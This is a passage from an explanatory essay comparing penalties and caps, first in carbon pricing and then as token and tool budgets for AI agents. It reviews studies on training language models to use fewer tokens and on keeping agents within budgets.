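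*Expecting the Unexpected* (2019), by the economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell, Frank Wolak and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins, used only information available before California's market opened to work out which prices were likely. It found that the price would very probably be at the floor or the ceiling. Emissions depend heavily on economic growth and on other policies, such as rules requiring renewable power. The uncertainty from these sources was much larger than the reduction that any politically acceptable price could bring about. If emissions turned out low, there would be more permits than companies needed even at the floor, and if emissions turned out high, no price below the ceiling would reduce them enough. Prices in between would balance the market only in a narrow range of cases.

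The same effect appears in the running example. Suppose a group of coding agents shares a cap that averages 6.4 million tokens per bug, and an internal charge adjusts to keep them within it. The designer keeps the charge between $3.20 and $4 per million tokens. Holding use at the cap would require a charge of $5.60 if the bugs are all hard and $1.60 if they are all easy. The charge is therefore always at one of its limits. Average use is 8 million tokens per bug when the bugs are hard and 4.8 million when they are easy, so it never matches the cap, and the designer has in effect chosen two penalty rates.

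With 100 agents working on unrelated bugs, this would rarely happen because the differences between the bugs mostly cancel out. The charge needed to meet the cap would stay between $3.20 and $4 about 95% of the time. Carbon markets are more like the first case because a recession or a cold winter affects most companies at once.

Limits on price are now common in trading systems, as a selection from the World Bank's list shows.

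| Trading system | Price per tonne in 2026 | How the rules manage the price |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, power and industry | $85 | A reserve changes the number of permits |
| Washington State | $65 | Floor, with a reserve of permits to contain high prices |
| Germany, transport and heating | $64 | Fixed price |
| United Kingdom | $55 | Floor at auctions, with a mechanism to contain high prices |
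| California | $29 | Floor, with a reserve of permits |
| Beijing | $15 | Floor and ceiling |
| China, national | $12 | None |
| Japan, started in 2026 | No price yet | Floor and ceiling |

Some carbon taxes have borrowed features from permit systems. Singapore gives free allowances to industries that compete with foreign producers, and the Mexican state of Guanajuato exempts the first 35 tonnes a company emits each year.

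### Taxes that lasted and taxes that did not

Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 and charges $155 per tonne, one of the highest rates in the world. Poland has taxed it since 1990, but at a rate so low that the World Bank rounds it to zero, so a carbon tax can evidently last for decades with little effect.

Sweden's carbon tax did reduce transport emissions. Julius Andersson, in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (2019), compared the country's transport emissions with those of a weighted mix of other rich countries, chosen to match Sweden before the tax began. Between 1990 and 2005, Sweden's emissions were on average about 11% lower than the mix's. Sweden had also extended its sales tax to fuel at about the same time, and Andersson attributed a reduction of about 6% to the carbon tax alone. For many years, Swedish industry paid a much lower carbon tax rate than drivers did.

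British Columbia's carbon tax started in 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars per tonne and rose to 30 by 2012, and the province used the revenue to cut other taxes. Economists often cited it as a model. Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers reviewed the evidence in 2015 and concluded that the tax had reduced the province's emissions by 5% to 15%. The province abolished the tax in April 2025.

The Canadian government ended its own consumer fuel charge in the same month. It had introduced the charge in 2019 for provinces without a comparable system and returned most of the revenue to households. The opposition had made abolishing the charge a central promise. The rate had reached 80 Canadian dollars per tonne when Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025 shortly before an election, set it to zero. H2 Bulletin attributes that year's 20% fall in the world's carbon tax revenue mainly to the end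 of the charge.

Canada kept its carbon price for industry, at 95 Canadian dollars per tonne in most provinces. A factory pays only for emissions above a standard for its output and earns credits if it emits less. Each extra tonne costs the factory the full price, but its total bill is small. Drivers paid the fuel charge on every litre, and many did not connect the rebate with the charge. The two policies gave similar incentives for each extra tonne, but voters turned against the fuel charge, which had the more visible bill.

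The evidence that carbon taxes are more likely to be abolished than caps is weak. The World Bank lists eight abolished carbon taxes and five abolished trading systems, but eleven of the thirteen were Canadian, so the list mostly reflects Canadian politics. Ontario cancelled a cap-and-trade market soon after it opened, and Australia repealed its carbon pricing scheme after two years.

### How much carbon prices have reduced emissions

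Emissions in the sectors that the European market covers fell by about 47% between 2005 and 2023, but this figure doesn't isolate the market's effect. Clean Energy Wire attributes the 15.5% fall in 2023, the largest on record, mostly to growth in renewable energy, which governments also subsidise. Dwyer cites a London School of Economics analysis that found the system "contributed to" a 41% reduction in industrial emissions over 2021–2023. That wording doesn't specify how much of the reduction the carbon price caused.

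The most thorough attempt to isolate the effect of carbon prices on emissions is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024), by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Klaas Miersch, Tarun Khanna and colleagues. It covers 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes, with 483 estimates in total. Each study compared actual emissions with an estimate of emissions without the policy, for example by following similar companies or regions that had no carbon price. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Most of the schemes had low prices.

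Carbon taxes and carbon markets both work to some degree. Their results don't show which works better, because the schemes also differ in price, in the industries they cover and in the other policies around them. A cap on power stations that can switch from coal to gas will look more effective than a tax on drivers who have no other way to get to work, even if caps are no better than taxes in general.

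A larger reduction in emissions would not settle Weitzman's question either. Answering it from the record requires knowing the best level of emissions in each year and how far emissions under each instrument were from that level. The European price collapse is closer to this kind of evidence than any average reduction, because it shows that a particular cap did not adjust to a particular shock.

### Which failures could happen to an agent

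Carbon prices are usually lower than the harm emissions cause. The World Bank's average for 2026 is nearly $21 per tonne, and the world average falls to about $6 when the 71% of emissions with no direct price are included. The American government's estimate of the harm was $37 per tonne when Pizer and Prest used it, and the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to about $190 in 2023.

Much of this comes from politics. In March 2026, ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, wrote to the Commission calling the EU carbon market an "existential risk" to key industries. Italy had already asked for the market to be suspended, while Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries argued for keeping it strong. A coding agent has no voters, foreign competitors or trade association, so the designer can refuse its request for a larger budget without political consequences.

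Revenue also distorts carbon policy, because a government that needs money has a reason to sell permits sooner, whatever that does to the price. The EU market has raised more than €270 billion since 2013, and the European Commission wants to use 400 million permits to fund about €30 billion of industrial investment between 2028 and 2030. A penalty on an AI agent's score raises no money, so the agent's designer doesn't have this incentive.

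Even without politics, bad forecasts can leave a cap too loose. The European cap became too loose when demand fell and when renewable power grew, and the same could happen to an agent's cap for similar reasons. Suppose a new version of the model needs fewer tokens, so that the marginal value of tokens is $4 per million lower at every level of use. In the flat case, if the designer changes neither the cap nor the penalty, the agent under the 6.4 million cap uses 6.4 million tokens on hard bugs and 4 million on easy ones, when 4.8 million and 1.6 million would be best. Under the $3.60 penalty, it uses 4.4 million and 0.4 million. The penalty's advantage grows from $1.50 to $2.10 per task. Models improve often, so a designer who prefers a cap should expect to keep lowering it.

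A fixed penalty would be too weak if the opposite happened, for example if a new use for the agent made tokens much more valuable. A penalty that is too weak is the more dangerous mistake if harm rises steeply with resource use, as it did with the bugs that crashed the server.

The spread of hybrids is some evidence that regulators find a pure price or a pure quantity limit unsatisfactory, but it is weaker evidence about which hybrid to choose. Most of the added rules protect companies and households from high prices by allowing more emissions. The equivalent for AI would allow more resource use, which would not help a designer worried about a crash. California's price floor is the more useful precedent because it keeps some incentive to economise when the cap turns out to be loose. A small charge per token would do the same under an agent's hard cap.

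### Permits and taxes for the AI industry

Several people have proposed applying these instruments to AI companies rather than to single agents. At that scale, lobbying, elections and revenue matter again.

Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI computation. Companies would receive a limited allowance of computing, and those that ran their models efficiently could sell what they did not use. They aim to reduce energy use and emissions, and to help academics and smaller companies, who cannot afford to compete by using ever more computing power.

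If the aim is lower emissions, though, computation is the wrong thing to cap. The same calculation causes far more emissions on coal power than on wind power, and a carbon price would reflect the difference. In Europe, power stations are also already under an emissions cap. When a data centre uses less electricity, the power company needs fewer permits and can sell the spare ones to a steelworks, so total emissions fall only if the reserve absorbs and cancels those permits. The proposal makes more sense as a way of rewarding efficiency or widening access. To widen access, the trading rules would have to favour newcomers, whereas the EU's early practice of giving permits to existing polluters favoured established companies.

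Christoph's proposal for risk-weighted compute permits addresses dangerous behaviour more directly. It would require more permits for a riskier use of computing power than for a safer use of the same amount. A regulator can let companies trade carbon permits freely because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The harm from computing power depends on how it is used, since the same amount might run a spelling checker or train a system that helps people to make weapons.

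The regulator has to set the weights before anyone knows the risks. If it thinks a training run is twice as risky as ordinary use and the run is really a hundred times as risky, the developer will pay far too little for the risk. Trading can make this worse, because permits go to whoever will pay the most, and that may be the developer of the most capable new system. As with the earlier tasks on separate machines, a permit market for computing would need a ceiling on each training run as well as on the total, and much of the protection against disaster would come from the ceiling on each run.

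Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models that the seller would collect with the price of the service. Its main purpose is to replace the income tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over work people now do. Unlike Pigou's tax, which is meant to reduce harm by getting people to use less of what is taxed, a tax meant to raise revenue works best when people keep using it.

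A token tax would also apply the same rate to harmless and harmful uses, so drafting a long contract would be taxed much more than writing one fraudulent email. Users could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, and sellers could avoid part of it by changing how they divide text into tokens. A token tax could still raise revenue, since all taxes lose some to avoidance, but these problems make it a weak safety measure.

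A compute tax would charge for the computing power used to train or run AI models. It could raise money, discourage waste or slow the development of larger systems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the last aim, arguing that a tax would do little to delay a dangerous system. An illustrative calculation supports him. If a developer triples its spending on training every year, a tax that doubles the cost of computing delays each new system by about seven and a half months. This delay happens only once, and systems then grow as fast as before. To keep slowing them down, the government would have to keep raising the rate, and a developer that expected enormous profits might pay it anyway.

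Weitzman's reasoning also favours a cap here if the harm arrives suddenly once a system becomes capable enough. A cap on the size of training runs would limit a developer however much money it had.

A cap on computing power limits what an AI system can do only indirectly. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a fixed cap allows a more capable system each year, and the government would have to halve the cap annually to hold ability at the same level. The European experience gives little reason to expect a government to do this. In 2026 the EU was proposing to tighten its emissions cap more slowly, under pressure from the industries it covers, and AI developers would have at least as much reason to lobby.

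A compute tax could still help limit harms that grow gradually, such as the strain that data centres put on a local electricity grid. A charge at busy hours would encourage developers to move flexible work to the night, and a mistake in the rate would be easy to correct.

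## How language models respond to penalties and caps

In Weitzman's model, the producer sees a price and adjusts to it correctly. Whether a language model does the same depends on how the designer applies the limit. The designer can use a penalty or a cap during training so that the model learns to use less, or write a price or a budget into the model's instructions. The surrounding software can also stop the model at run time, regardless of its training or instructions. Models respond so differently in these three settings that evidence from one is a poor guide to the others.

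### What the formula needs from the agent

The formula assumes that an agent under a penalty uses more tokens where they are worth more. To relax this assumption, let *r* be the correlation between the agent's use and the value shock. If use is right on average and varies as much as the formula expects, the penalty's advantage over the cap becomes

Δ = σ²(2*br* − *b* − *h*)/(2*b*²)

When *r* is 1, this is the original formula. In the flat case of the running example, where *b* is 1, *h* is 0.25 and σ² is 4, the formula gives 4*r* − 2.5 dollars per task, so the penalty does better only if *r* is above 0.625. Even if marginal harm were perfectly flat, *r* would have to exceed 0.5. If the agent's use varies for reasons unrelated to the task's value, *r* is 0 and the cap is better by $2.50 per task.

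The agent also has to respond to the penalty by a predictable amount. If it consistently treats every dollar as 50 cents, the designer can correct for this by doubling the $3.60 penalty to $7.20. An erratic response is harder to correct. Suppose the agent heeds the penalty on half its tasks and ignores it on the rest, where it uses 12 million tokens on a hard bug and 8 million on an easy one. The cap is then better than the penalty by $2.55 per task. Raising the penalty would only distort the agent's behavior on the tasks where it already responds correctly.

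### A charge for each token in training

The simplest training penalty sets the reward equal to accuracy minus λ times length, where λ is the penalty per token. The reward is highest at the length where one more token raises the chance of a correct answer by λ. Suppose a correct fix is worth $100 and the designer charges $4 per million tokens. Then λ is four percentage points per million tokens, and the agent should keep working as long as another million tokens raises its chance of success by more than that.

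The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the training program makes the better-scoring ones more likely in future. Because the model never solves the equation, whether it ends up near the optimum depends on how well this search works.

Few experiments measure how much use falls when the penalty rises. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives one comparison, for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. One version of their training penalises tokens that look redundant, but only in correct answers that run over a length limit. Raising this penalty by 60% shortened the average answer by 21%, from 2,291 tokens to 1,806, and accuracy on four mathematics tests stayed at about 36%. A single comparison cannot show how the response changes at other penalty levels. A higher price never makes a firm in Weitzman's model use more, but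 Zeng and colleagues warn that too much pressure can make a language model repeat itself, so that its answers get longer as its accuracy collapses.

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried an ordinary penalty on length, which failed. They gave a model up to two points for accuracy and deducted up to one point in proportion to length. The model learned to write as little as possible, and its accuracy fell to zero. The same thing happened when they raised the reward for accuracy to five points.

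This collapse probably comes from how the model searches for better answers, because the optimum does not explain it. With five points at stake, a model that used its full allowance and solved a quarter of the problems would still outscore one that wrote nothing. But shortening an answer earns a guaranteed reward immediately, while finding a short correct solution may take many attempts. The model can therefore learn to shorten its answers long before it learns to keep them correct.

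### Training against a cap

Yang and colleagues did better with a cap. They gave the model three problems at a time and 5,120 tokens to solve them all, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. The reward did not penalize token use, but any tokens the model used on the first problem were no longer available for the third. The shadow price of the shared cap was therefore the accuracy lost on later problems.

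After training on 3,000 such groups, the models were tested on one problem at a time, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters used 16% to 32% fewer tokens than before training on each of five mathematics tests, and its accuracy improved on all five. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer, but its accuracy fell on two of the tests, although Yang and colleagues describe accuracy as consistently maintained or improved.

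An even simpler cap gives no reward to any answer that passes a fixed length. Earlier researchers had found that training this way lost accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blamed the training method rather than the cap, and identified three faults in it:

- Cutting answers off makes the rewards noisy, so the standard training method, which scales them within each problem as in *LACONIC*, becomes unreliable. Liu and colleagues scaled them across the whole batch of problems instead.
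- The standard method limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token. This limit mostly affected uncommon words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, so the model stopped exploring. They loosened it.
- At the start of training, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the problems, usually because every attempt was too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40% of them. Neither kind of problem shows the model which attempts are better, so they discarded both and drew new ones.

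With these changes and a cut-off at 4,000 tokens, the researchers trained two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on about 40,000 competition problems. Across five mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 69% shorter on average, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's became 77% shorter. Both models also became more accurate on every test. The larger model's answers averaged 2,405 tokens, compared with 3,209 to 5,482 under four rival methods.

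A stronger model fared less well. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with a 6,000-token cut-off, its answers became 55% shorter, but its score on the difficult AIME competition fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspected that the public training problems were too easy for it. Adding only part of the changes from training to the original model restored the score but made the answers somewhat longer.

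They then tried other length penalties with the same improved training. None gave answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the cut-off did, and each traded some accuracy for brevity or the reverse. This weakens Yang and colleagues' conclusion that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties for controlling length, which they based on one form of penalty at two settings. Adaptive Length Penalty and the adjustable penalty in *LACONIC* also shortened answers without a collapse. Once training works properly, a penalty and a cap can reach much the same combinations of length and accuracy, which is close to Weitzman's result that prices and quantities are equivalent under full knowledge.

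### What a trained model learns

A model trained under a cap may have learned to judge which problems need more work, or only to write less. Comparing its token use on a hard test and an easier one gives some indication of which. In the table, each arrow separates the figures before and after training, and the last column is average tokens on AIME divided by average tokens on MATH, an easier set of problems.

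| Starting model | Cap in training | Average tokens | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens relative to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | 4,000 per problem | 10,499 → 2,466 | 29.8 → 34.4 | 3.1 → 2.1 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 4,000 per problem | 7,747 → 2,405 | 55.4 → 55.6 | 3.3 → 2.0 |
| JustRL, 1.5 billion | 5,120 for three problems | 5,945 → 2,628 | 40.0 → 33.3 | 2.7 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 5,120 for three problems | 10,802 → 8,479 | 70.0 → 83.3 | 4.0 → 4.7 |

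The first two rows use the 2024 competition, and the others use the 2025 one. Each competition has only 30 problems, so Qwen3's 13-point gain amounts to four problems and JustRL's loss amounts to two.

In three of the four models, the gap between hard and easy problems narrowed. A cap would tend to narrow it, since it most affects the problems that need the most tokens. Some narrowing is harmless if the original model was wasting tokens on hard problems, as the rise in the DeepSeek models' accuracy suggests. Qwen3, the exception, still averaged about 17,500 tokens per AIME problem, over three times what it had been allowed for three problems together in training. It had learned to save tokens, mostly on easier problems, but not to stay within the budget.

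The clearest sign of better judgment is that training shortened wrong answers the most. Liu and colleagues counted the reasoning steps in the larger DeepSeek model's answers to AIME problems. Training cut the average from 736 steps to 131 for wrong answers and from 245 to 108 for right ones. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues studied also used more resources when they failed, which lowers the correlation between use and value. If the same training worked on coding agents, it would remove much of that waste and strengthen the case for a penalty.

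Shorter answers do not guarantee lower total token use. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model could write 128 answers to an AIME problem in 52 seconds, less time than the original model took to write one, and at least one of the 128 was right for 80% of the problems. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage of efficiency, and it does save time. But at the trained model's average answer length, 128 answers use about 27 times as many tokens as the original's single answer. To limit total use, a designer has to cap the number of answers as well as the length of each.

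### A cap the model has not trained for

Cutting off a model's answers lowers its accuracy much more than training it to be concise does. Zeng and colleagues cut off a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers at 2,048 tokens on four mathematics tests. Its average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its answers hit the cap. Even on the easiest test, accuracy fell from 92% to 59%. Two versions of the same model trained to be concise averaged 1,886 and 2,026 tokens per answer and scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

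This comparison makes training look better than it should in two ways. First, the untrained model kept every answer within the budget of about 2,000 tokens, while the trained versions met it only on average. They could use up to 8,192 tokens on any one answer, and on AIME problems they averaged 2,253 and 2,532, more than the untrained model could use on any answer. Second, the original score of 62.4% also came from a test with a cap of 8,192 tokens. The untrained model averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME problems under that cap, so many of its answers must have hit it. With a higher cap it might have scored higher, and the trained versions would then compare less favorably.

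Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by cutting off every model at 4,000 tokens. Their trained models beat the original DeepSeek models and two rival methods on both AIME and Olympiad problems. So training does help models perform under a cap, even if the thirty-point gap in the Qwen3 test overstates how much.

Larger models also perform much worse when a cap interrupts them. Zeng and colleagues tested several with caps from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, averaged over all the problems in the four tests.

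| Cap (tokens, approximate) | Gemini 3 Flash: accuracy (%) | Gemini 3 Flash: average tokens | Qwen 3.6 Plus: accuracy (%) | Qwen 3.6 Plus: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,008 | 0.1 | 1,016 |
| 4,000 | 58.6 | 2,860 | 21.0 | 3,727 |
| 8,000 | 73.8 | 4,106 | 38.5 | 6,492 |
| 16,000 | 90.4 | 4,802 | 55.9 | 10,678 |
| 32,000 | 91.4 | 4,844 | 80.0 | 15,207 |

A cap of 16,000 tokens barely lowers Gemini's accuracy but lowers Qwen's by 24 points. A designer who changes models without changing the cap could therefore lose a lot of accuracy for no obvious reason. A charge per token would let the wordier model keep going on problems where it was close to an answer, if it responded to the charge.

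The token allowance in these figures is a poor measure of use, because most answers finish before they reach a generous cap. Doubling Gemini's cap from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raised its accuracy by 16.6 points but its average use by only about 700 tokens. Measured against the allowance, marginal value seems to fall steeply, which would mean a large *b*. Each extra thousand tokens of Gemini's allowance adds about 17 points between the first two rows and almost nothing between the last two. Per thousand tokens actually used, the gain was 28 points at first, then 12, then 24 for each of the last two steps, with no steady decline.

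An unfinished answer usually scores nothing, and raising the cap lets more answers finish. The table therefore mainly reflects how many tokens different problems need, not what another thousand tokens would add to an answer that is already complete. A designer who estimated *b* from the table would mistake differences between tasks for diminishing returns within one task.

Giving a model several problems at once also leads it to use fewer tokens on each. Yang and colleagues found that this happened at run time even with an untrained model. Its accuracy on one competition fell from 85% with one problem to 22.5% with five, while the accuracy of the version trained on groups of three fell from 87.5% to 50%. Untrained models under this pressure seem to cut useful reasoning along with the waste.

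### A price or a budget in the instructions

Writing a limit into the instructions is the easiest method but the least dependable. Zeng and colleagues told commercial models to think for at most 2,048 tokens. On the 2025 AIME problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 1,419 tokens, below the limit, and got 70% right. xAI's Grok-4.20, in its reasoning mode, averaged 8,450 tokens, about four times the limit, and got 96.4% right.

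In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 80% of the AIME problems right at its lowest effort setting, using an average of 1,074 tokens, but only 43.3% at its highest, using 1,556. Extra reasoning would not normally lower accuracy this much, so a cut-off near the stated limit may have interrupted the longer attempts. If so, a tight cap can reverse the effect of an effort setting, and designers should adjust the two together.

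Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied prices more directly. They asked six open models 500 questions about people, products and other things that had come up in real chats. Before each answer, the model could search the web. Its instructions gave the price per search, a total budget of $10,000, and how many questions it had answered and searches it had made. The researchers varied the price. At $50 per search, for example, the budget covered 200 searches.

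When the instructions also stated how many searches remained, most models searched less as the price rose, but they regularly went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the limit, followed by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Llama and Mistral models hardly reacted to the price. When the models had to work out how many searches remained, none controlled its spending. The calculation takes one division and one subtraction, so the models probably had trouble keeping track of the budget.

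The models were also poor at choosing when to search. Wu and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a search actually improved the answer, and found little agreement between this ranking and the models' choices. The standard is demanding because the ranking uses results that nobody could know in advance, and the models saw the questions one at a time. Still, a penalty's advantage comes from cutting the least valuable use first, and these models showed little ability to do that.

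The experiment was closer to a test of a cap than of a penalty in Weitzman's sense. Unspent money had no other use, so a sensible model would have spent the whole budget on its most promising searches, whatever the price. The price only determined how many searches the budget would cover. The experiment therefore shows that models are bad at following a stated cap. It did not test how they would respond if each search lowered their score.

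With no price on tool use, GPT-5.5 also misjudged when it needed tools. It searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85 out of 1 for factual accuracy, the same as when it could not search. Searching on the right 39% would have raised its score to 0.94. On a set of multiplication problems, it got 99% right unaided but used a calculator on 66% of them. The calculator was free, but the same overuse of a paid service would be expensive.

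Using a different search service, GPT-OSS-120B searched on 79 of the 173 questions where searching would have improved its answer, and on 65 of the 327 where it would not. The correlation between searching and benefiting is about 0.27, which gives a rough idea of *r*. It differs from the formula's *r* because it ignores the size of each benefit and the model faced no charge. But it is far enough below the 0.625 required in the flat case that a designer should not assume an untrained agent will reach that threshold.

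Agents on longer tasks have similar difficulties. Lin and colleagues found in *BAGEN* that agents keep using resources on tasks they are unlikely to finish. Reminders of the remaining budget seem to help. In 2025, Tengxiao Liu and colleagues reported in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that allowing web-search agents more tool calls did not by itself improve their results. The agents made better use of a larger allowance when a small add-on called Budget Tracker regularly showed them how much they had used and how much was left. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models did better when they could see the number of remaining searches.

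### Letting another program decide

The designer can leave the model unchanged and let a separate program decide when it searches. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model could answer a question well without searching. They gave the available searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With enough searches for 40% of the questions, a Qwen3 model scored 0.78, compared with 0.74 when it made its own choices, and a Gemma model scored 0.71, compared with 0.67.

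However, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better choosing for itself when it could search for only 20% of the questions, and the classifier made a Mistral model worse at arithmetic word problems. The classifier also had an unfair advantage, since it ranked all the questions before giving out any searches, whereas the model's choices counted in the order it made them until the budget ran out. Still, the results suggest that a model's internal activity contains information about its needs that its decisions do not fully use. An outside program that used this information to divide a fixed total among agents would work like the shared cap described earlier, without relying on the agents to state their needs accurately.

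*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with outside control on tasks that required several paid tools. Each task had a fixed budget, and each tool had a price per call. When agents received only a report of their spending after each call, even strong models often overspent because they retried failed calls and followed unproductive leads. Models with better reasoning kept to the budget more often by being too cautious, which left many feasible tasks unfinished.

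Their alternative, INTENT, checks each call before the agent makes it. A second model simulates the rest of the plan as if every tool worked as intended. INTENT then divides the price of each planned call by its estimated chance of giving the agent the result it needs, to allow for retries. For example, suppose the agent has $7 left and plans a $2 search with a 50% chance of success, followed by a $3 data request with a 75% chance. The plan nominally costs $5, but INTENT counts each step as $4 and blocks the search because the expected total of $8 exceeds the remaining $7. INTENT then gives the agent the projected sequence of calls so it can make a cheaper plan. A designer willing to take more risk can scale the estimate down.

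Liu and colleagues report that INTENT kept agents within budget and completed substantially more tasks than the methods they compared it with. Their scoring favors INTENT somewhat, because a run that goes over budget counts as a failure however good its answer is. INTENT intervenes while the agent still has enough money to finish a smaller version of the job, whereas an ordinary cap, as in Avilla's demonstration, interrupts the agent once the money is gone.

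INTENT's forecasts treat retries as independent, although an agent may learn from a failed call. They also depend on the second model's estimates, and if those are too pessimistic, the agent will abandon tasks it could have afforded. INTENT enforces a budget that somebody else has chosen and does not help decide whether the last dollar of that budget was worth spending.

### Choosing between a penalty and a cap for a given model

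These experiments suggest that, for a model that has not trained under a limit, a cap works better than a price in the instructions. If the correlation between such an agent's resource use and the value of its tasks is 0.3, the cap is better by $1.30 per task in the flat case, even though the original formula gives the penalty a $1.50 advantage. If training raised the correlation to 0.9, the penalty would be better by $1.10. These correlations are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation before and after training.

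The cap has to be generous, though. A cap that barely affects a model trained to work under one can halve the accuracy of a model without that training, and the harm from failed work may then outweigh the tokens saved. The designer can start by measuring how many tokens the model uses in successful runs, and set the cap above the amount most of those runs need.

A model trained with a per-token penalty is a better candidate for one, at least at the rate used in training. *DLER* and *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* show that models can learn to use fewer tokens, but Weitzman's producer also adjusts when the price changes. Neither experiment changed the penalty after training to see whether the model's token use changed with it. A designer who expects to revise the penalty often would need a model trained on many different rates.

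The evidence also covers a narrow range of tasks and models. The training experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Coding agents face longer tasks and less certain feedback, although Lamb and colleagues have trained one under both a penalty and a cut-off. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the most advanced OpenAI models in these tests, are no longer the company's latest. Newer models may follow a stated budget more closely, and an operator can check this cheaply by giving an agent the same tasks at several prices.

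These studies add evidence about the agent's response but none about *h*, because, like the experiments behind the earlier estimates of *b*, they did not measure harm to anyone else. To estimate *h*, an operator would have to vary the number of agents on a shared system and record the effect on everyone else's work.

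## Measuring use and enforcing the limit

A resource penalty works only if the designer can count every unit the agent uses and the agent's choices respond to its score. A hard cap requires less measurement, because the designer only has to detect when use passes one level, but the designer also needs a way to stop the agent there. Weitzman's formula assumes these conditions hold. Where measuring use or stopping the agent is difficult, that difficulty can matter more to the choice between a penalty and a cap than the slopes of marginal value and marginal harm.

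### Pass-fail tests and full counts

Weitzman noted in a 1974 footnote that prices may be at a great disadvantage when measuring output continuously is expensive but a pass-fail test is cheap. His example is an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby streams. A tax would require recording how much pollutant seeps into the ground, which is hard to do, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment.

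For tokens, this gives a cap little advantage. Providers already count tokens to bill for them, and software that stops an agent at 6.4 million tokens needs the same running count as a penalty would. The advantage matters more for resources that no system counts automatically. An operator can hardly measure how much of other people's attention an agent takes up, but can easily check whether it has emailed anyone outside its team.

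Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that enforcement costs explain many real quantity rules, such as the American "blue laws" that ban Sunday liquor sales. If Sunday sales were taxed more heavily instead, a shop could record them as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to check the books to find out. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open, and any passer-by can report it.

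In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an enforcer gains *A* from proving a violation, and proof costs *c* under either rule. Finding an unpaid tax costs a further *K*, while finding a breach of the quantity rule costs nothing. If *A* is greater than *K* + *c*, the tax is better because it lets only those firms operate whose activity is worth more than the harm. If *A* lies between *c* and *K* + *c*, nobody looks for unpaid taxes, so only the quantity rule is enforced. That rule shuts down the whole industry, which is an improvement only because they assume that the unregulated industry does more harm than good.

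For example, a reviewer at a software company might gain $40 from proving that a team's agent broke a rule. The proof would take $10 of the reviewer's time, and searching the logs would take another $50. The reviewer would enforce a ban on paid outside services, which doesn't require the search, but not a charge for each use, which does. The company could raise the reward above $60, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that high rewards encourage false accusations.

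The argument is much weaker for limits above zero. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that neighbours and competitors can rarely tell whether a firm has exceeded a licensed amount, just as they can rarely tell whether it has paid a tax. Anyone who sees an agent pay an invoice knows that it has broken a ban on payments, but they would need a counter to know that it had passed 6.4 million tokens.

### When people can break the limit

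Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, extends Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities to cases where some firms cheat. Firms report their own compliance, and the regulator inspects only a random share of them because inspections are expensive. A firm that fails an inspection pays a fine and must comply in the next period. A tax and a quota still work equally well if the regulator knows the costs and benefits of control, but if it doesn't, weak enforcement improves the quota relative to the tax.

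The reason is that firms are most likely to break a quota when complying is expensive. Emissions therefore rise when cutting them costs more than expected, which a strictly enforced quota would prevent. With the symbols used for the agent, the formula in Montero (2004), *Markets for Environmental Protection*, becomes

Δ = γσ²[*b* − (2 − γ)*h*]/(2*b*²)

Here γ (gamma) is the share of would-be cheats that comply in any period because the regulator caught them in the previous one. With γ at 1, this is Weitzman's formula. With weaker enforcement, the penalty is better only if *b* is greater than (2 − γ)*h*. If *h* is 0.6 and the other figures match the running example, the penalty is better by 80 cents per task under full enforcement. If the regulator inspects one firm in four, γ is 0.2 and the cap is better by about 3 cents. Weak enforcement also makes the choice less important, since the difference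 disappears as γ approaches zero.

This could apply to a company that tells its teams to keep their agents under a token limit and audits a quarter of them. The teams with the hardest bugs would be the most likely to exceed it. It doesn't apply to software that stops every agent at the limit, because nobody decides whether to comply. A counter that fails at random doesn't bring the benefit either, because the extra tokens go to easy and hard bugs alike. And if high use would crash a server, teams with the hardest bugs could still crash it by exceeding the limit.

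### A penalty inside the agent and a cap outside it

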